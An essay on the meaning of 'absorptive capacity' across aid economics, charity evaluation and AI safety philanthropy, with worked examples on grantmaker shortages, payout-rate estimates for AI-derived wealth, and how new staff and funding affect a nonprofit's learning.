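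Growth may also be the wrong return to measure. Temple and Van de Sijpe found that aid raised household consumption more than it raised investment. A donor who wants poor families to eat better might be satisfied with a program that adds nothing to growth. Haider cites other researchers who conclude that capacity makes sense only relative to a particular objective, so that no method could establish a country's capacity in general.

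Results from individual projects avoid some of these problems. Patrick Guillaumont and Rachid Laajaj used the World Bank's ratings of its projects to test whether projects succeeded less often in countries that received more aid. The success rate fell sharply as aid rose in countries with stable exports, but didn't clearly fall in countries with very unstable exports, where it was highest among those receiving the most aid. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney think this is because aid cushions vulnerable countries against shocks. They also found that projects in the least developed countries failed more often on average, but succeeded more often as aid increased, at least up to a point.

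If they are right, a donor who looks at average success will send money to the wrong places, because the countries with the worst records may gain most from additional aid. But donors may give the most to those unstable countries they already expect to use aid well, which would produce a similar pattern even if aid had no cushioning effect.

**Aid may weaken institutions.** A government that gets its money from donors may tax less and feel less need to answer to its citizens. Donors may also hire away its best officials. The evidence on taxes is again mixed. One study found that grants reduced tax revenue but loans did not, while another found that Uganda's government didn't reduce its tax effort when aid rose. Most of this research covers short periods, but institutions could take decades to weaken. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney also doubt that more taxation always makes governments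 more accountable, and point to the heavy taxes that African governments imposed on farmers in the 1970s.

Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney blame much of the damage on how donors give aid. Donors often require particular policies in return, so officials end up justifying their decisions to foreigners. They would rather tie aid to results, such as fewer child deaths, and let governments choose how to achieve them. They concede that few donors seemed likely to adopt this approach, partly because aid agencies would have to change how they work. Tying aid to results might also penalize a government for a drought, so donors would have to allow for events the government couldn't control.

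### A reason or a pretext

In the earlier version of their paper, Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney warn that absorptive capacity reflects a genuine concern about effectiveness but is also "a possible pretext to limit or postpone an increase of aid volume". They don't document a case in which a donor used it this way, and one would be hard to prove, because a donor who doesn't want to give more can use the same words as one who fears waste.

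When a country struggles to absorb aid, donors can change how they give it. If a ministry can't keep up with twelve sets of forms, the donors could agree on one set. If a government can't pay its share of a dam, they could pay for the whole dam. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney observe that donors prefer to work on the recipient's administration, which is useful but slow, rather than change their own behavior. Haider describes a method by Robert Lamb and Kathryn Mixon based on the premise that donors' plans are easier to change than societies. Before starting a police training program, for instance, the donor would check whether the likely recruits can read, and if they can't, it could add reading lessons to the course.

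## How do effective altruists and AI safety funders use the word "absorb"?

Aid agencies asked how much capital a country could use well, and donors who choose among charities have long asked a similar question about individual organizations. For years, these donors called the answer a charity's "room for more funding". In *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*, a blog post more than 14 years old, GiveWell's staff admitted that they had struggled with the question since GiveWell began. They tried to gain confidence in a charity as a whole, usually by examining activities that made up more than half of its budget. They also checked its accounts for warning signs and asked the charity what it would do with more money.

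Looking at the whole organization made sense because a charity that gets $1 million for its best program can often move its own money from that program to a worse one. Asking the charity whether it needs more money is a weaker check, since few charities will tell a donor they have enough.

The EA Forum's reference page *Room for more funding* defines the term as a measure of an organization's "capacity to absorb additional donations". It warns donors that if returns are falling, a charity's average past results will overstate what the next donation does. It also describes a charity with steeply diminishing returns as having no room, which is not quite right. Suppose one charity's last million dollars did 10 units of good and its next million would do 6, while another charity always does 2 units per million. If funders require at least 5 units per million, the first charity has room despite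 its steep decline, and the second has none.

Piper (2021) reported in *Should charities spend your money now* that some critics thought GiveWell was "thinking too small" when it held back money its best charities couldn't absorb. GiveWell was claiming only that the charities it had already found couldn't absorb the money, and it expected to find others as good within a few years.

### Too little talent or too little pay?

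A charity that can't use more money often lacks staff, and by 2014 some people were calling such organizations "talent-constrained". *Constraints on effective altruism* lists texts on the subject, the oldest of which is a March 2014 post by Vipul Naik on LessWrong, an online forum. Naik took the term to mean that an organization would give up enough money to pay several people at its current salaries in order to hire one superstar, and asked why it didn't offer the superstar that money.

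Naik considered several answers. The organization may not have the cash, in which case its real problem is funding. It may want people who will accept low pay, as a sign that they care about the mission. Unequal pay may upset the other staff, or funders may dislike high salaries. Naik thought it misleading to call an organization talent-constrained if the right people don't exist at any salary, because it is then complaining that it lacks something it could never have. One reader replied that talented people do exist but are hard to recognize. Another worried that higher pay would attract more impostors.

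Avoiding unequal pay can make a new hire much more expensive. If the invented nonprofit with twenty staff that studies deception in AI models offers a newcomer $50,000 more than its usual salary, and then has to give everyone else the same raise, the offer costs it an extra $1.05 million a year. It could sensibly refuse even if it valued the newcomer's work at $500,000. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (Behar, 2019) notes that about a third of the respondents to a 2017 survey of effective altruist leaders had this worry.

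The idea of a talent shortage spread anyway. In 2015 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote an article urging readers to focus more on talent gaps than on funding gaps. In 2017 organizations rated their own constraints on a scale from 0 to 4, giving talent an average of 2.5 and funding 1.2.

These ratings are hard to interpret because people defined "talent-constrained" differently. 80,000 Hours called an organization talent-constrained if people who could take an important job there would typically help it more by taking it than by earning money elsewhere and donating. Behar preferred to use the term for an organization that couldn't readily hire the people it needed despite offering competitive pay. Suppose an engineer could earn $150,000 at a company and donate $40,000 of it to a nonprofit, or work for the nonprofit at a salary of $80,000, doing work it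 values at $200,000. The nonprofit is talent-constrained by the first definition but may not be by Behar's, because $80,000 may not be competitive pay.

Behar thought that funding gaps often cause talent gaps, which would make Naik's suspicion right in many cases. He had little data on how much effective altruist organizations paid compared with other employers, so he proposed a survey. He also didn't think money would always be enough, and pointed readers to a 2013 GiveWell post titled *We can't (simply) buy capacity*.

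By then 80,000 Hours had retreated from the general claim. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018), it accepted part of the blame for the confusion and explained that problem areas usually lack specific skills, not talent in general. Behar described a shortage of experienced managers and policy experts alongside a surplus of junior applicants, so employers could struggle to hire while applicants struggled to find work. One graduate of a leading university had applied for more than 20 jobs in seven months without success.

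### From spare money to spare applicants

In July 2021 Todd made some rough guesses for 80,000 Hours about how much money and how many people effective altruism had. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion but were giving away only about $420 million a year, around 1% of it. He called the excess of money over people a funding overhang, and illustrated it with semi-made-up numbers:

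| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Committed people | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income from the money at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

Todd wrote of money that donors "deploy", which is the donors' decision, whereas how much a charity can absorb depends on the charity. A low rate of giving therefore doesn't show that charities can't absorb more. Todd listed good reasons for donors to wait, such as learning more about where to give or hiring staff to evaluate grants. The 1% figure also understates how fast donors gave, because the $420 million estimate dates from early 2020, before much of the rise in committed wealth. Donors could also spend the overhang on people outside the movement, such as academics, although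 Todd thought they would miss some especially good opportunities that way.

Todd's figures imply that about $18 billion of the $46 billion was the wealth of the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a large part of the overhang disappeared with it.

Meanwhile, some people had started to describe careers by how many job seekers they could absorb. Savoie (2022), in *High absorbency career paths*, asked readers to imagine 100 people choosing between career A, which has two openings and does one unit of good per person, and career B, which has 100 openings and does half a unit per person. If all 100 apply for A and the 98 who fail give up on doing good through their work, they achieve 2 units. If all 100 choose B, they achieve 50. The best split, with two people in A and 98 in B, achieves 51.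 Savoie listed AI safety research as a low-absorbency career and policy work as a high-absorbency one.

A commenter asked whether absorbency just meant that some careers have more slowly diminishing returns. In a version of the commenter's example, the first person in career A adds 1,000 units and each later person adds 10 fewer, while the first person in career B adds 200 and each later person adds 1 fewer. The first 80 people should all choose A. The 81st would add 200 units in either career, and from then on about ten of every eleven newcomers should choose B. Career A stops being the better choice for most people even though it never fills up, which is enough to support Savoie's argument.

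Marius Hobbhahn applied the idea to AI safety in 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. He argued that existing organizations were not growing fast enough to absorb all the capable people who applied. From his own hiring round and from rejections he had seen elsewhere, he guessed that capable people outnumbered places by between 2 and 20 to 1. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high figure was for people who would need up to half a year and a good mentor. He admitted that he had no solid method and that, as the founder of a new organization, he was biased toward thinking the field needed more new organizations.

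The field's shortage of places therefore depended on a minimum standard, just as a country's capacity for capital does. To hire everyone suitable, AI safety groups would have needed to double in size if they accepted only people who were useful within a month, or grow twentyfold if they were willing to train people for half a year. Hobbhahn thought funders should offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. He responded to the objection that the field lacked mentors by saying that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers.

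### A shortage of grantmakers in 2026

Money was scarce for many AI safety groups when Hobbhahn wrote, but by 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, had plenty. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to charities GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is hard to reconcile with the more than $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety, since almost nothing would be left for its other causes. Coefficient may be counting some multi-year commitments in one total and only this year's payments in the other.

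Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient thinks the main obstacle now is on the funders' side. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of the money depends on a tiny number of people who can find and check good projects. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away another $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 more grantmakers.

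Muehlhauser was advertising these jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important. But others had made the same complaint before, including in the 2019 Forum post *EA is vetting-constrained*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists each funder's staff alongside its giving, which makes it easier to see where one grantmaker is responsible for a lot of money.

If Muehlhauser is right, an outsider could easily mistake a funder's shortage of grantmakers for a limit on what the field can absorb. Suppose ten groups could each use $5 million well, but the funder's only grantmaker has time to investigate four of them. The funder spends $20 million and keeps the other $30 million. The field appears able to absorb only $20 million, but hiring two more grantmakers would let the funder support all ten groups without any change in the field. Muehlhauser doesn't say whether the applicants Hobbhahn described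 have since found jobs, although faster grantmaking would presumably help some of them.

New donors may depend on the same few people. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient reorganized its work into separate funds, including one for AI safety, that outside donors can join. Donors who join don't have to hire their own staff, but they add to the amount that Coefficient's staff have to give away.

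### Checking the $37 billion estimate

Much of the recent talk about absorption began with Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI had created about $370 billion in philanthropic assets:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, then worth $850 billion. Its share was worth about $220 billion.
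- Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. If they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, they would give away about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees would have about $60 billion set aside for charity. An earlier estimate was $20 billion to $40 billion, when the company was worth $350 billion. Had that sum grown in line with the company, it would be $51 billion to $103 billion, so Ransohoff's figure is near the low end.

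If donors spent 10% of the total each year, they would give about $37 billion, or roughly 6% of what Americans now give to charity. Ransohoff also considered a scenario in which both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year. That comes to $111 billion, which she rounded down to about $100 billion.

The result depends heavily on the payout rate. Ransohoff considered 10% fairly conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax deduction immediately but let them choose charities later, pay out 20% to 25%. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, discussed her estimate at a July event, which the magazine Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?* He put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and called a 10% rate "not a crazy assumption". But he suspected that the OpenAI Foundation, which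 held more than half of the money, would eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out only 5% a year.

The other speaker, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich (not the Robert Reich who worried about Monsanto), was more doubtful. He said that even wealthy people have tended to give about 1% or 1.5% a year. The table applies these rates to Ransohoff's figures.

| Assumption | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic founders and employees | Total per year |
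|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays out 10% | $22 billion | $15 billion | $37 billion |
| The foundation pays 5%, the others 10% | $11 billion | $15 billion | $26 billion |
| The foundation pays 5%, the others 1.5% | $11 billion | $2 billion | $13 billion |
| Assets double and everyone pays 15% | $66 billion | $45 billion | $111 billion |

The $13 billion is probably too low, because Reich's rate describes what rich people give in general, while Ransohoff counted only money already pledged or likely to be set aside for charity. The foundation could also exceed 5%, which is a legal minimum. But pledges and deductions don't require anyone to give quickly. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and Reich pointed out that their high average payout rate includes both people who empty their accounts within a few years and people who leave the money there for life. Spending in the early years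 could also be much slower than in any row of the table. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which would be less than 0.5% of its $220 billion.

Berger later told a reporter that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving. TNW observed that he was essentially restating Ransohoff's model and that his foundation could benefit from the money, so his statement doesn't independently confirm her estimate. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicted that the new wealth would be less transformative than people expected. Its author had heard similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott. Scott's example also partly counts against the prediction, because she did give away billions of dollars quickly.

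One part of the estimate has been firmer since Anthropic filed to go public in October. The founders' pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the initial offering price, not $90 billion. That change alone would raise Ransohoff's total to about $392 billion and a 10% payout to about $39 billion. Whether 10% is the right rate matters far more, and the new share price doesn't help answer that.

### Who absorbs what?

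Ransohoff used the verb "absorb" in two ways. She thought American philanthropy as a whole could probably absorb another $50 billion a year without much trouble, because it already handles about $600 billion, but that the world had far too few great organizations to absorb the money. Both claims can be true because the second is only about organizations that these particular donors would admire. A food bank could use some of the $50 billion, but a donor who wants to fund only ambitious research groups wouldn't count it as one of those organizations.

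At the Asterisk event, Reich complained that donor-advised funds "absorb potential philanthropic capital" without producing a matching social benefit, because the money usually sits in an investment account. He was using "absorb" to mean almost the opposite of putting money to use. TNW used the word to mean little more than "receive" when it reported that American philanthropy was about to absorb $40 billion a year.

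*The Overlooked Absorptive Capacity of Locally-Led Organizations*, a Forum post about the coming wave of donations, treats capacity as spread across many small groups and argues that donors could combine it. On this view, a list of what each group could absorb by itself would leave out what the groups could do together. The author concedes in a comment that some work, such as changing policy on lead exposure, may need one large organization with influence.

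| Text | Wording | Money or people | Who or what absorbs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper, 2021 | "capacity to absorb" | Money | The best charities GiveWell knew of |
| Savoie, 2022 | "absorbency" | Job seekers | A career path |
| Hobbhahn, 2023 | "absorb" | Capable applicants | AI safety organizations |
| Ransohoff, 2026 | "absorb" | Money | All American philanthropy, or only great organizations |
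| TNW, 2026 | "absorb" | Money | American philanthropy |
| *The Overlooked Absorptive Capacity of Locally-Led Organizations* | "absorptive capacity" | Money | Many local groups together |

The full phrase "absorptive capacity" also appears in the GiveWell employee's 2026 comment. A commenter on Ransohoff's essay also used it, writing that the real constraint on the new wave of giving was absorptive capacity, not money. These examples seem to date from around the 2026 surge, though there may well be earlier ones. Neither Savoie nor the commenter gave a source for the term.

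This makes it look unlikely that the usage came directly from Cohen and Levinthal. Savoie introduced "absorbency" as a less common phrase, which would be odd for someone borrowing an established term from management research. Todd compared money, people and ideas with capital, labor and productivity in economic growth models, and Behar took his tools from labor economics. Funders may have got the phrase from aid economics, since GiveWell and many of its donors work on global poverty and would have met people who used it. But "absorb" and "capacity" are also ordinary words, and people could easily have put them together without reading any economics.

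Coefficient's staff also use "capacity" in the term "capacity-building", which covers university groups and other programs that help people start careers in AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys of people working in the field and promising newcomers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named, unprompted, a program or organization that Coefficient's team was funding as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. Because the surveys covered only these groups, they can't show how many participants the same programs failed to influence. But if the programs work, some of today's spending increases the number of people later grants can fund.

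### Putting a number on the AI safety field

Few people have published a figure for how much money AI safety could absorb in a year. According to the 2026 forecast, the field could responsibly spend at most $0.92 billion in 2028. Muehlhauser's philanthropists hope to spend far more, tens of billions within several years, although that total includes investments as well as grants.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a page of the Longterm Wiki, gives much more detailed figures. It uses "absorptive capacity" to mean the amount of a given safety budget that the field could use productively, and cites no source for the term. It assigns an "absorptive rate" to each level of spending, from 70–85% at $1 billion to $2 billion a year down to 20–40% at $30 billion to $50 billion or more.

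These rates are not evidence of how much the field can absorb. A language model wrote the entire wiki, mostly through Anthropic's Claude Code. The rates have no citation, and the wiki's creator has warned that any uncited percentage may well be Claude's guess. The page also contradicts itself. In one place it gives a lack of researchers as the limit on all spending below about $10 billion a year, but in another it gives a lack of institutions as the limit between $5 billion and $10 billion. It estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety, while the summary of another page on the wiki gives 1,100 for 2025.

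The page is still a useful example of how the phrase can mislead, because it doesn't define the rate. If the rate is the share of the whole budget that does some good, the field would use $9 billion to $15 billion productively out of $30 billion, and $10 billion to $20 billion out of $50 billion. The field would absorb more money in total, but comparing low estimates with low and high with high, the last $20 billion would add only $1 billion to $5 billion of productive spending, or 5 to 25 cents per dollar. A donor who read "20–40%" as the return on the next dollar would expect 20 to 40 cents.

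## Does the theory about knowledge apply to money and to new staff?

Funders may have taken the phrase "absorptive capacity" from Cohen and Levinthal, and research on how firms learn may show how much money a charity could use, but either claim could be true without the other. A donor who looks up the phrase might assume both, because so many articles cite Cohen and Levinthal that the donor will probably come across them first.

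### Where the phrase came from

Cohen and Levinthal presented the term as their own. In 1990 they wrote of "what we call" a firm's absorptive capacity. Most of the sixty or so works in their reference list are about psychology, organizations or the economics of innovation, and none is about foreign aid. In their 2003 review, *Absorptive Capacity*, Van den Bosch, Van Wijk and Volberda note that the 1989 paper introduced the concept as a firm's "learning" or "absorptive" capacity. The alternative name is weak evidence that Cohen and Levinthal wanted a plain description and were not adapting an older theory of absorption.

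A missing citation is weak evidence, though. Economists had been using the phrase for about thirty years when the 1989 paper appeared in the *Economic Journal*, so Cohen and Levinthal may well have heard it. In 2015 the same journal published an article in which Aghion and Jaravel credited them with having "introduced the notion of absorptive capacity" and thanked both men for comments. Neither seems to have insisted on mentioning the development economists. But people who comment on a draft rarely object to being given credit, and "notion" may refer only to the knowledge sense.

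Management scholars disagree about the origin of absorptive capacity. *Possibilities of Knowledge Absorptive Capacity Research in the Field of Business Administration* (2021) describes Cohen and Levinthal as adapting a concept from macroeconomics. It cites Adler for the older concept but cites no statement by Cohen or Levinthal that they had adapted it. In 2003 Volberda and his co-authors wrote that Cohen and Levinthal coined the term, while noting that Kedia and Bhagat had already used it in a 1988 article on technology transfer between countries. A few years later, *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, by Volberda, Foss and Lyles, credited Kedia and Bhagat with coining it. That is wrong, since Adler's 1965 study has the phrase in its title. The published version doesn't list Adler in its references. It places the concept's roots in research on organizational learning from the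 1980s, including an article co-written by Lyles.

Kedia and Bhagat wrote about knowledge that moves between countries, so their work could plausibly link the capital sense to the knowledge sense. But Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 paper doesn't cite them either. Cohen and Levinthal may have adapted the economists' idea, but nobody has shown that they did.

There is even less evidence about where funders got the phrase. GiveWell was estimating "room for more funding" long before the 2026 talk of absorptive capacity, so funders already had the idea and borrowed at most a name for it. A writer who took the name from management research would probably mention prior knowledge or assimilation, and one who took it from aid economics might mention countries. Shared wording is a weaker clue. A 1949 summary of a World Bank speech and Piper's 2021 article on GiveWell both contain "capacity to absorb",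 which could mean that the phrase passed from aid officials to charity evaluators, or just that it is an obvious way to put the point. The name seems most likely to have come from ordinary speech, perhaps with some influence from people who had worked in aid. An early memo or a grantmaker's recollection would be better evidence than similar wording.

### Money needs no prior knowledge until someone spends it

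Cohen and Levinthal's three steps of recognizing, assimilating and applying don't fit a bank transfer very well. Nobody at the invented nonprofit that studies deception in AI models needs training to see that $4 million is worth having. The source also matters much less. A million dollars from a shoe manufacturer buys as much computing as a million dollars from an AI researcher, while a paper on shoe manufacturing would be useless to the staff. (Donors' conditions are a partial exception, since a charity that has learned one foundation's forms can handle that foundation's next grant more easily.)

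Spending the money well does require knowledge. Someone has to decide which experiments should get computing time and what, if anything, the results show. Cohen and Levinthal mention that personal computers at first spread faster among people and firms that had already used mainframes or minicomputers. Any buyer could get the same machine for the same price, but some had a better idea of what to do with it. The experienced firms were probably also larger and richer, so experience may explain only part of the difference.

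But an organization can also fail to use money for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. The nonprofit may be waiting for a visa, a lease or a delivery of chips. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would not help with those delays, although a funder might reasonably describe them all as limits on what the nonprofit can absorb.

Money and knowledge also add up differently across a field. Ten groups that can each use $2 million well can together use $20 million, provided they aren't competing for the same people. But if each of the ten can use the same 40 papers, the field can use 40 papers, not 400. So one can ask how many dollars AI safety can absorb in a year at a stated minimum return, but there is no matching total for knowledge.

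| | Outside knowledge | Money | New staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to receive it | Someone who notices that it matters | A bank account | A job, a project and a supervisor |
| Needed to use it well | Related knowledge, and colleagues who can apply it | Good projects and people to run them | Time with experienced colleagues |
| Can two groups use the same unit? | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Effect on later learning | Makes related findings easier to learn | Depends on what it buys | Often negative at first, positive if people stay |

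### New staff take up capacity before they add to it

Cohen and Levinthal see hiring as one way, though only a partial one, for a firm to gain absorptive capacity. In the funding sense, new staff are what an organization may or may not have the capacity to absorb. The same person can fit both descriptions. On her first day, a researcher from the lab that closed might spot an important paper that everyone else at the nonprofit would have missed. But she also needs a supervisor, and if she is like the chemists Lee and Allen studied, she may need a year or two to learn whom to tell about the paper.

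Suppose the nonprofit's eight senior researchers are each willing to spend a quarter of their time on supervision, and each newcomer needs a fifth of one researcher's time. The nonprofit can then train 8 × 0.25 / 0.2 = 10 newcomers at a time. If five of the ten learn to supervise others and stay, it will have 13 supervisors and can train 16 newcomers at a time. If those five leave for AI companies, it can still train only ten. A funder estimating how many people the nonprofit can take on over five years therefore needs to know how many of its trained researchers stay.

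In the funding sense, absorbing a person means finding useful work for them. In the knowledge sense, a firm absorbs what people know, which it can do without employing them. The nonprofit could learn a new method from a visitor who stays for two weeks, but learn almost nothing from ten excellent researchers if it hired them and had them label data all day.

### Does spending build capacity, or does capacity limit spending?

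In Cohen and Levinthal's model, research spending raises a firm's absorptive capacity. As funders use the term, absorptive capacity limits how much an organization can usefully spend. Taken literally, the two ideas lead to opposite advice about funding a group that knows little about an area. A funder who follows the model might pay the group to do research there so that it can learn, while a funder who treats capacity as a limit would wait until the group was stronger.

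Adler had already combined them. Although his definition took co-operant factors as given, he allowed that a project might increase them. A low return in the early years could then be acceptable if the return over the project's whole life reached the minimum. Suppose the nonprofit gets $1 million a year for three years to work in a new area. It produces half a useful study in the first year, two in the second and five in the third. That averages 2.5 studies per million dollars, which is above a minimum of two. A funder who judged the grant only on its first-year results would have stopped it.

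Almost anyone with a disappointing grant could use this argument, so it matters whether spending builds capacity. The evidence from firms is mixed. According to *R&D/Returns Causality*, statistical tests typically find that a firm's research and its rivals' research reinforce each other, as the theory predicts. But this result is odd for the largest firms. If one firm does half of an industry's research and ten others do 5% each, the small firms may mostly be finding out what the large one already knows. One possible explanation is that the link between research spending and returns reflects something innate to firms, which the paper's subtitle calls "organizational IQ". In that case a clever firm would spend more and earn more, but a mediocre firm couldn't become clever by raising its budget.

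In *Absorptive capacity, socially enabling mechanisms, and the role of learning*, Lewin, Massini and Peeters (2020) also regard research spending as important but not sufficient. They stress the routines by which a firm finds outside knowledge and connects it with its own work. They cite a review of the capabilities behind innovation, in which Xu, Arrieta and Fey found that the way firms allocated R&D resources had the weakest effect.

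Funders could also make the opposite mistake and give research too little credit for building capacity. Aghion and Jaravel cite work by Griffith and colleagues, who found that economists greatly underestimate the value of R&D to society if they ignore how it helps people learn from others. A funder who counted only the nonprofit's own studies might miss that its staff had learned to use other people's research.

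### Using other groups' research

Cohen and Levinthal's theory applies most directly to AI safety when an organization has to absorb knowledge rather than money or new staff. This is an inference, because their evidence comes from students, engineers and manufacturers. But when other groups publish several relevant findings a week, the nonprofit has much the same problem as the paint company had with microbiology. A researcher who has trained a model to deceive people is more likely to see why a new training method matters than one who has only read about deception.

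Cohen and Levinthal conjectured that firms do more of their own research as their technology comes to depend on more fields. They expected carmakers to expand their research when cars began to use microelectronics and new ceramics. Work on deception might draw on training methods, the internal workings of models and the psychology of lying. The nonprofit may therefore need to do a little work in each field, including those where it will never lead.

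A safety group may have more reason to do this than a company has. A company has to worry about competitors profiting from its findings, but a group that wants AI to be safer should be glad when others use what it finds. Spillovers should therefore discourage its research much less, although groups still compete for grants and credit.

A funder could measure this kind of capacity without asking the nonprofit to rate itself. Outside experts would list 20 findings from the past year that should have mattered to the nonprofit's work, because the staff can't name the papers they missed. The staff might have noticed 12 of them, be able to explain 6, and have changed an experiment because of 2. The funder could repeat the exercise with new findings a year after making a large grant. Twenty findings would be too few to detect a small improvement, but enough to show whether the main problem was noticing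 papers, understanding them or using them.

### Judging proposals in an unfamiliar field

A grantmaker also has to recognize the value of what outsiders offer. Suppose a grantmaker who knows AI policy well receives 50 proposals on computer chip security, ten of them good. If she can't tell which are good and funds ten, she should expect to fund two good ones. A specialist might find seven. The grantmaker would also have trouble judging the results of the projects she funded and would rarely hear what became of the ideas she rejected, so she might go on believing that the field has few good projects, much like the managers in the lockout example.

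She could ask specialists for advice. Cohen and Levinthal count knowing who has useful expertise, inside and outside the firm, as part of the knowledge a firm needs. But she would still need enough background to choose good advisers and to decide what to do when they disagree.

Research on companies that expand abroad suggests she should be careful even in fields that seem familiar. According to Lewin and colleagues, managers often wrongly assume that a new foreign market resembles one they know, especially when the two countries are close together. Experience can also make managers underestimate how much they still have to learn. By analogy, a grantmaker who moves from AI policy to technical AI safety might make more of these mistakes than one who comes from malaria prevention and knows she is a beginner. This is a guess, and the policy expert's knowledge of AI could easily outweigh the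 risk.

Lewin and colleagues also report that the manufacturer 3M told its managers not to kill new product ideas, and to provide enough resources to make and sell a little, so that they could learn from the market. A grantmaker could likewise make a few small grants in an unfamiliar field, partly to learn how to judge the next proposals. Her spending would then build her capacity, as a firm's research does in Cohen and Levinthal's model. Small grants would teach her less about projects that work only on a large scale, such as the power station that needed a smelter.

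Muehlhauser described a shortage of grantmakers and forecast how quickly Coefficient's new grantmakers would move money, while Cohen and Levinthal's theory is about how well newcomers choose. If the theory applies, people from outside the field should make noticeably better grants in their third year than in their first. Coefficient could check this by having someone rate old grants without knowing who made them or when, though it would also have to account for whether newcomers were given easier or harder cases.

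### How an organization can grow without learning

Suppose the nonprofit accepts both the $4 million and the ten researchers. Before the newcomers arrive, each of the eight senior researchers spends four hours a week reading other groups' work. The newcomers need 80 hours of supervision a week, so each senior researcher has to find ten hours. Reading is easy to postpone, so the senior researchers stop doing it. The newcomers each read for four hours a week, which raises the nonprofit's total reading time from 32 hours a week to 40. But only the newcomers now read, and they know less than the senior researchers about which of the nonprofit's experiments a new finding could improve.

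After a year, the nonprofit has spent the whole grant and filled all ten posts. It has absorbed everything in the funding sense, and it may have produced several good studies. But it may use fewer outside findings than when it was smaller.

This could also happen if researchers from the same lab kept working mainly with one another, using the methods they brought. The nonprofit would then employ people with new knowledge that its older staff didn't acquire. Deadlines could also get in the way. Cohen and Levinthal cite David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg's observation that joint research ventures have come under increasing pressure to pursue short-term goals. They explain this partly by the cost to member firms of assimilating the results. A grant with frequent milestones might put similar pressure on the nonprofit's staff to finish the experiments they had promised, even after a new paper had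 made some of them pointless.

The nonprofit can also use part of the grant to prevent all of this. It could hire research managers, stagger the new researchers' start dates, or pay two senior people to spend a day a week with other groups. Whether it learns more depends on both the size of the grant and how it spends the money.

### In defense of the loose use

Funders who talk about absorbing money aren't misusing Cohen and Levinthal's term. Words can gain new senses, and in this case the term was applied to capital before it was applied to knowledge. The older sense also covered more than money. The foreword to Adler's study includes foreign aid among the things a country might absorb, and defines aid as capital plus technical assistance, which includes experts and training.

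A better defense is that all three senses depend on the same sound idea, that a useful thing may do little good without something else. Capital needs managers and skilled workers, a scientific finding needs people who know enough to use it, and a grant needs someone to lead the project. Adler described the aim of policy as making the return on investment in poor countries fall as slowly as in rich ones, which requires more of whatever else capital needs. A funder who pays to train research managers is trying to do the same for AI safety.

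Economists now use the phrase in both older senses, even for the same countries. In a growth model that Aghion and Jaravel describe, the productivity a country gains by copying others in a year is

rate of imitation × (productivity at the world frontier − the country's own productivity).

Suppose productivity at the frontier is 100. A country with productivity of 40 and an imitation rate of 0.1 gains 6, which is 0.1 times its gap of 60. A country with productivity of 20 has more to copy, but if its rate is only 0.05, it gains 4. Its rate may be lower because a country that is further behind needs more skilled workers to catch up, an idea that Aghion and Jaravel regard as fully in line with Cohen and Levinthal. A shortage of these workers could also limit how much foreign capital the country can use well. An economist could correctly call either problem limited absorptive capacity, as long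 as readers knew which one was meant.

People go wrong when they treat evidence about one sense of "absorptive capacity" as evidence about another. The pooled studies of firms, for example, are about learning from outsiders, not spending grants, so a funder can't use them to judge whether the nonprofit would waste its fourth million dollars. The funder would learn more from what similar groups achieved after their budgets grew by two-thirds in a year.

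## What does "limited absorptive capacity" leave out of a funding decision?

A funder who hears that a nonprofit has limited absorptive capacity doesn't know what minimum return the speaker has in mind, what the nonprofit is short of, or how much time it would have to grow. She also doesn't know whether the limit comes from the nonprofit or its funders, or whether "absorb" means spending the money or getting good results from it. In 2026, people who disagreed about how much new money charities could use often assumed different answers to these questions.

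### Allardice's case for real limits

In 2020, when donors and governments wanted to get cash to people quickly during the pandemic, GiveDirectly grew from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million. Allardice is proud that the money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but he writes that the growth nearly broke the organization. Many staff burned out. GiveDirectly also took risks that he wouldn't take again, and in several places only luck prevented a catastrophe.

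Some delays are hard to shorten at any price. GiveDirectly needs one to two years to open in a new country, because it has to get government approval, register with mobile-money companies and find a director whom both officials and recipients trust. In its early years it thought meeting officials was a waste of money. Then rumors spread in Uganda that it was buying votes, and nobody in the government knew it well enough to vouch for it. It had to stop work with millions of dollars ready to send, and needed two years to recover.

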